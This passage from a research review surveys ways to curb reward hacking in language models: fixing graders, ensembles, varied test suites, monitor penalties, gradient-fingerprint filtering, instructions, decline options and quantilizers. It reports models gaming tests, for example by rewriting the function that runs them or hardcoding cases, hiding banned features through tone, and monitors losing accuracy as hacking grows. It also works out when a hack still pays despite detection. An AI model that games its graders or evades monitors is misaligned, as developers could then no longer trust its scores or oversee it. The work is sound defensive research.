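The researchers trained another copy of the model on the complete test suite. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, so a good enough grader did change the model's behaviour. But it still answered questions about how hacks work almost as well as before. When the researchers brought back the flawed suite after 80 steps, hacking reached 25% within 22 steps, whereas the original model had taken 164.

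The fast return suggests that the model kept much of what it had learned about the grader. But it could also have relearned to hack quickly without any planning, because it was still hacking 3% of the time, while the original model started with almost no hacks for training to reinforce.

More training does not substitute for repairing the grader. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on their gridworlds. The visible reward rose but the hidden score did not improve, because the models settled on a strategy that raised the visible reward before they discovered the intended one. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve this.

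### Harsher and more varied graders

Developers can also make the training reward more conservative. Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models with reinforcement learning as well as best-of-N. In the reinforcement learning tests, combining the models' scores conservatively reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it without lowering performance.

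An agent trained against an ensemble can learn to predict the ensemble's lowest score and plan against that prediction, just as it could with a single grader. It will find fewer exploits, but training will favour those that work on every member, as happened in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

Another idea is to vary the grader from task to task, so that the agent can't rely on any one loophole. This resembles training a policy on several simulators and switching between them at random. If there are three test suites, each with a different loophole, and the agent can't tell which it faces, a trick that works on only one suite passes a third of the time. If effort doesn't matter, the agent then does better with honest work on any task it can solve more than a third of the time.

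On harder tasks, the trick is still more likely to pass than an honest attempt. An agent might also combine all three tricks in one submission and pass every time. Varied graders would therefore help most on tasks where the agent has the least need to cheat, and they would help little if it could identify the suite or combine its exploits.

The nearest evidence comes from a more extreme case, in which Beigi and colleagues trained one copy of their hacking model on completely random rewards. Within 70 steps, the share of hacks on which it did well on all three questions fell from 74% to about 15%, and only 4% to 7% of its submissions looked like hacks. Training with the correct reward had not reduced this understanding. But random rewards can't teach a model to do its task, so the result doesn't show that a useful mixture of graders would have the same effect.

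### Penalties from a monitor

A developer who can't see the agent's forecast can still penalise the behaviour it leads to. In a comparison of several such penalties, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with one loophole, which let the model write its own version of the function that ran the tests. The model tried this in 0.09% of answers before training and hacked 79% of the time after 200 steps with no protection.

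The researchers then added monitors that flagged suspected hacks. They either subtracted a penalty from the reward for flagged answers or left those answers out of training. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about zero, and leaving out flagged answers kept it below 1%. The model learned to program at least as well as one trained without the loophole.

Imperfect monitors gave less reliable results. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, used for penalties, still let one of three training runs turn to hacking. The researchers explain why with a short calculation. An undetected hack earned 3.5 points, a detected one earned 0.5, and an honest but wrong answer also earned 0.5. With 90% of hacks caught, a hack was worth

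$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

points on average, so it still paid better than failing honestly.

If a successful hack gains $g$ points over an honest failure and the monitor catches a share $r$ of hacks, a penalty of $c$ points deters hacking only when $rc > g$. Here $g$ is 3, so the penalty must exceed 3.3 points if the monitor catches 90% of hacks and 4.3 if it catches 70%. If the monitor also wrongly flags 30% of honest answers, a 4.3-point penalty would lower a correct program's score of 3.5 by about 1.3 points on average.

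False alarms harmed learning. A language model acting as judge caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks but judged only half of all answers correctly. Penalties based on its verdicts still protected against hacking, but the trained model became worse at programming. Leaving out the flagged answers was less effective, and two of three runs turned to hacking. A classifier that read the model's activations worked better. It was only 80% accurate during training, but penalties based on it prevented hacking in all three runs.

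In runs where the model began reward hacking, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one run, the answers grew much longer, and the judge was worse at assessing long answers. There were too few runs to establish that the model was learning to evade its monitors, but a penalty does create an incentive to do so. The model's reasoning mode was switched off, so the comparison doesn't show how a model that can plan how to evade a monitor would respond.

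Models can also hide their methods when there is no monitor to evade. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The model still conveyed nationality through tone. The researchers suspect it was already reluctant to mention nationality, which affected what it tried during training.

Another option is to remove suspicious reasoning before a round of training. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate how a model's weights would have to change to make a given chain of thought more likely. They compress each result into a short "fingerprint" and sort the fingerprints into two groups. A stronger model then reads 16 examples from each group and decides which group contains the hacks.

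They tried this on mathematics problems that contained the answer disguised as an ID number. The table gives accuracy without help from the loophole:

| Training | True accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the loophole, untreated | 5.7% |
| With the loophole, stopped early | 30.5% |
| Stopped early, then trained on random correct answers | 32.0% |
| Stopped early, then trained on answers that passed the filter | 37.1% |
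| Without the loophole | 48.4% |

Most of the improvement over the untreated model came from stopping early. The filter added about 5 points more than choosing correct answers at random. On programming tasks, the filtered model reached 23.3%, compared with 19.6% at the early stopping point and 36.5% without the loophole.

Limiting how far training can change a model involves a similar compromise. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) restricts the directions those changes can take. Tighter restrictions suppress hacking more but may hinder learning.

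### Instructions and a way to decline

Instructions can affect a trained model's planning without retraining. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried two kinds of instruction in the settings described earlier. They told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, and they gave them a way to decline impossible tasks.

Telling the models not to use the exploit reduced hacking in all of them except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely hacked anyway. Hacking almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell much less in the programming ones. The instructions named the exact exploit, such as hard-coding test cases. A general warning would probably reduce hacking less, and a developer who knew of every exploit could often fix the grader instead.

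The option to decline greatly reduced hacking by the OpenAI and xAI models. On average, it left hacking by the other models unchanged or slightly increased it. The option helped more in data entry than in programming. In data entry, where models could skip the task with the missing description, hacking fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model.

Declining an impossible task doesn't earn a passing score, so an agent that cared only about its score, and knew how the grader worked, would have ignored the option to decline. The models may have inferred something from the instruction about what their users wanted, or they may have assumed that the grader would reward declining. Telling the models the score for declining could help separate these explanations.

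If the score does count declining as a success, even a purely score-seeking planner has a reason to decline. In the earlier example of an impossible task, disguising a stolen answer was worth 0.10 to the agent and honest work −0.10. Giving a truthful "I can't do this" a score of 0.20 would make it the best plan. But if that score is too high, the agent will decline difficult tasks that it could have solved.

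Giving models a way out does not always stop them from cheating, even if they sometimes use it. Vaid's agents also had one, and nearly all of them still copied an accepted cheat.

### Limiting the search instead of repairing the scorer

If searching harder finds more errors in a scorer, an agent could search less. Jessica Taylor proposed a formal version in 2016. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, ranks the actions by estimated value, and picks one at random from the top share $q$, such as the top 1% when $q$ is 0.01.

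No action can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any non-negative cost $c$, including one that nobody thought to measure, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

If one base action in 10,000 is a harmful hack, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ chooses such a hack at most 1% of the time, however highly the scorer rates it. Best-of-100 has the same limit, but the limit for best-of-N rises with N, while the quantilizer's stays at 1% however many candidates it examines. The drawback is that a brilliant legitimate solution that occurs once in 10,000 attempts also has at most a 1% chance of being chosen.

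A program that ranks finished answers could cap how much more likely any answer becomes relative to a base distribution. InferenceTimePessimism is a closely related method that also uses such a cap. It is unclear what the base distribution would be inside a chain of thought, because a model doesn't draw its ideas independently and may write down only some of them. If training has already made hacks common among the model's first ideas, the cap gives little protection.

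Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. An agent that makes ten choices in a row with $q = 0.1$ can make a particular sequence up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as before. To keep the original limit, the developer would have to apply the rule to whole plans.

The nearest practical control developers have is to reduce a model's reasoning effort, but in the experiments described earlier, effort had only a weak and mixed effect on hacking.

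In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Alex Turner argues that all these repairs leave the underlying problem in place. He objects to building agents whose aim is to find plans that some evaluator rates highly. Even with a more careful evaluator, such an agent has a motive to look for the evaluator's mistakes, because a plan that fools the evaluator serves its aim as well as a good plan does.

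Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about making plans that his mother would rate highly. Only the second child gains from plans that his mother would overrate. Turner's alternative is to train agents that care directly about the intended outcome, so that no part of the agent is trying to get past a grader.

One reply is that every planner has to compare plans. An agent that cares about working hard must still estimate which plan involves the most work, and the optimizer's curse applies to those estimates. Turner answers that such an agent does not want to be fooled, so if a strange plan looks extremely good, the agent has a reason to distrust the estimate, check it or stop searching for stranger plans. In this report's terms, the agent would still make belief errors but would want to correct them, and it would have no reason to exploit specification errors.

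Another reply is that training with a grader doesn't have to produce an agent that cares about the grader. The argument is about an agent's goals, so it doesn't rule out training with reward models or test suites. That distinction seems right, but it is only somewhat reassuring, because Højmark and colleagues found that o3 became more inclined to follow its grader as training went on.

A more practical difficulty is that Turner offers no tested way to train the kind of agent he prefers. Højmark and colleagues' test could help find one. If a new training method made a model give more weight to the intended outcome, the model's grader gap should shrink, and its hacking should stay low even after it learned that its grader would accept a hack.
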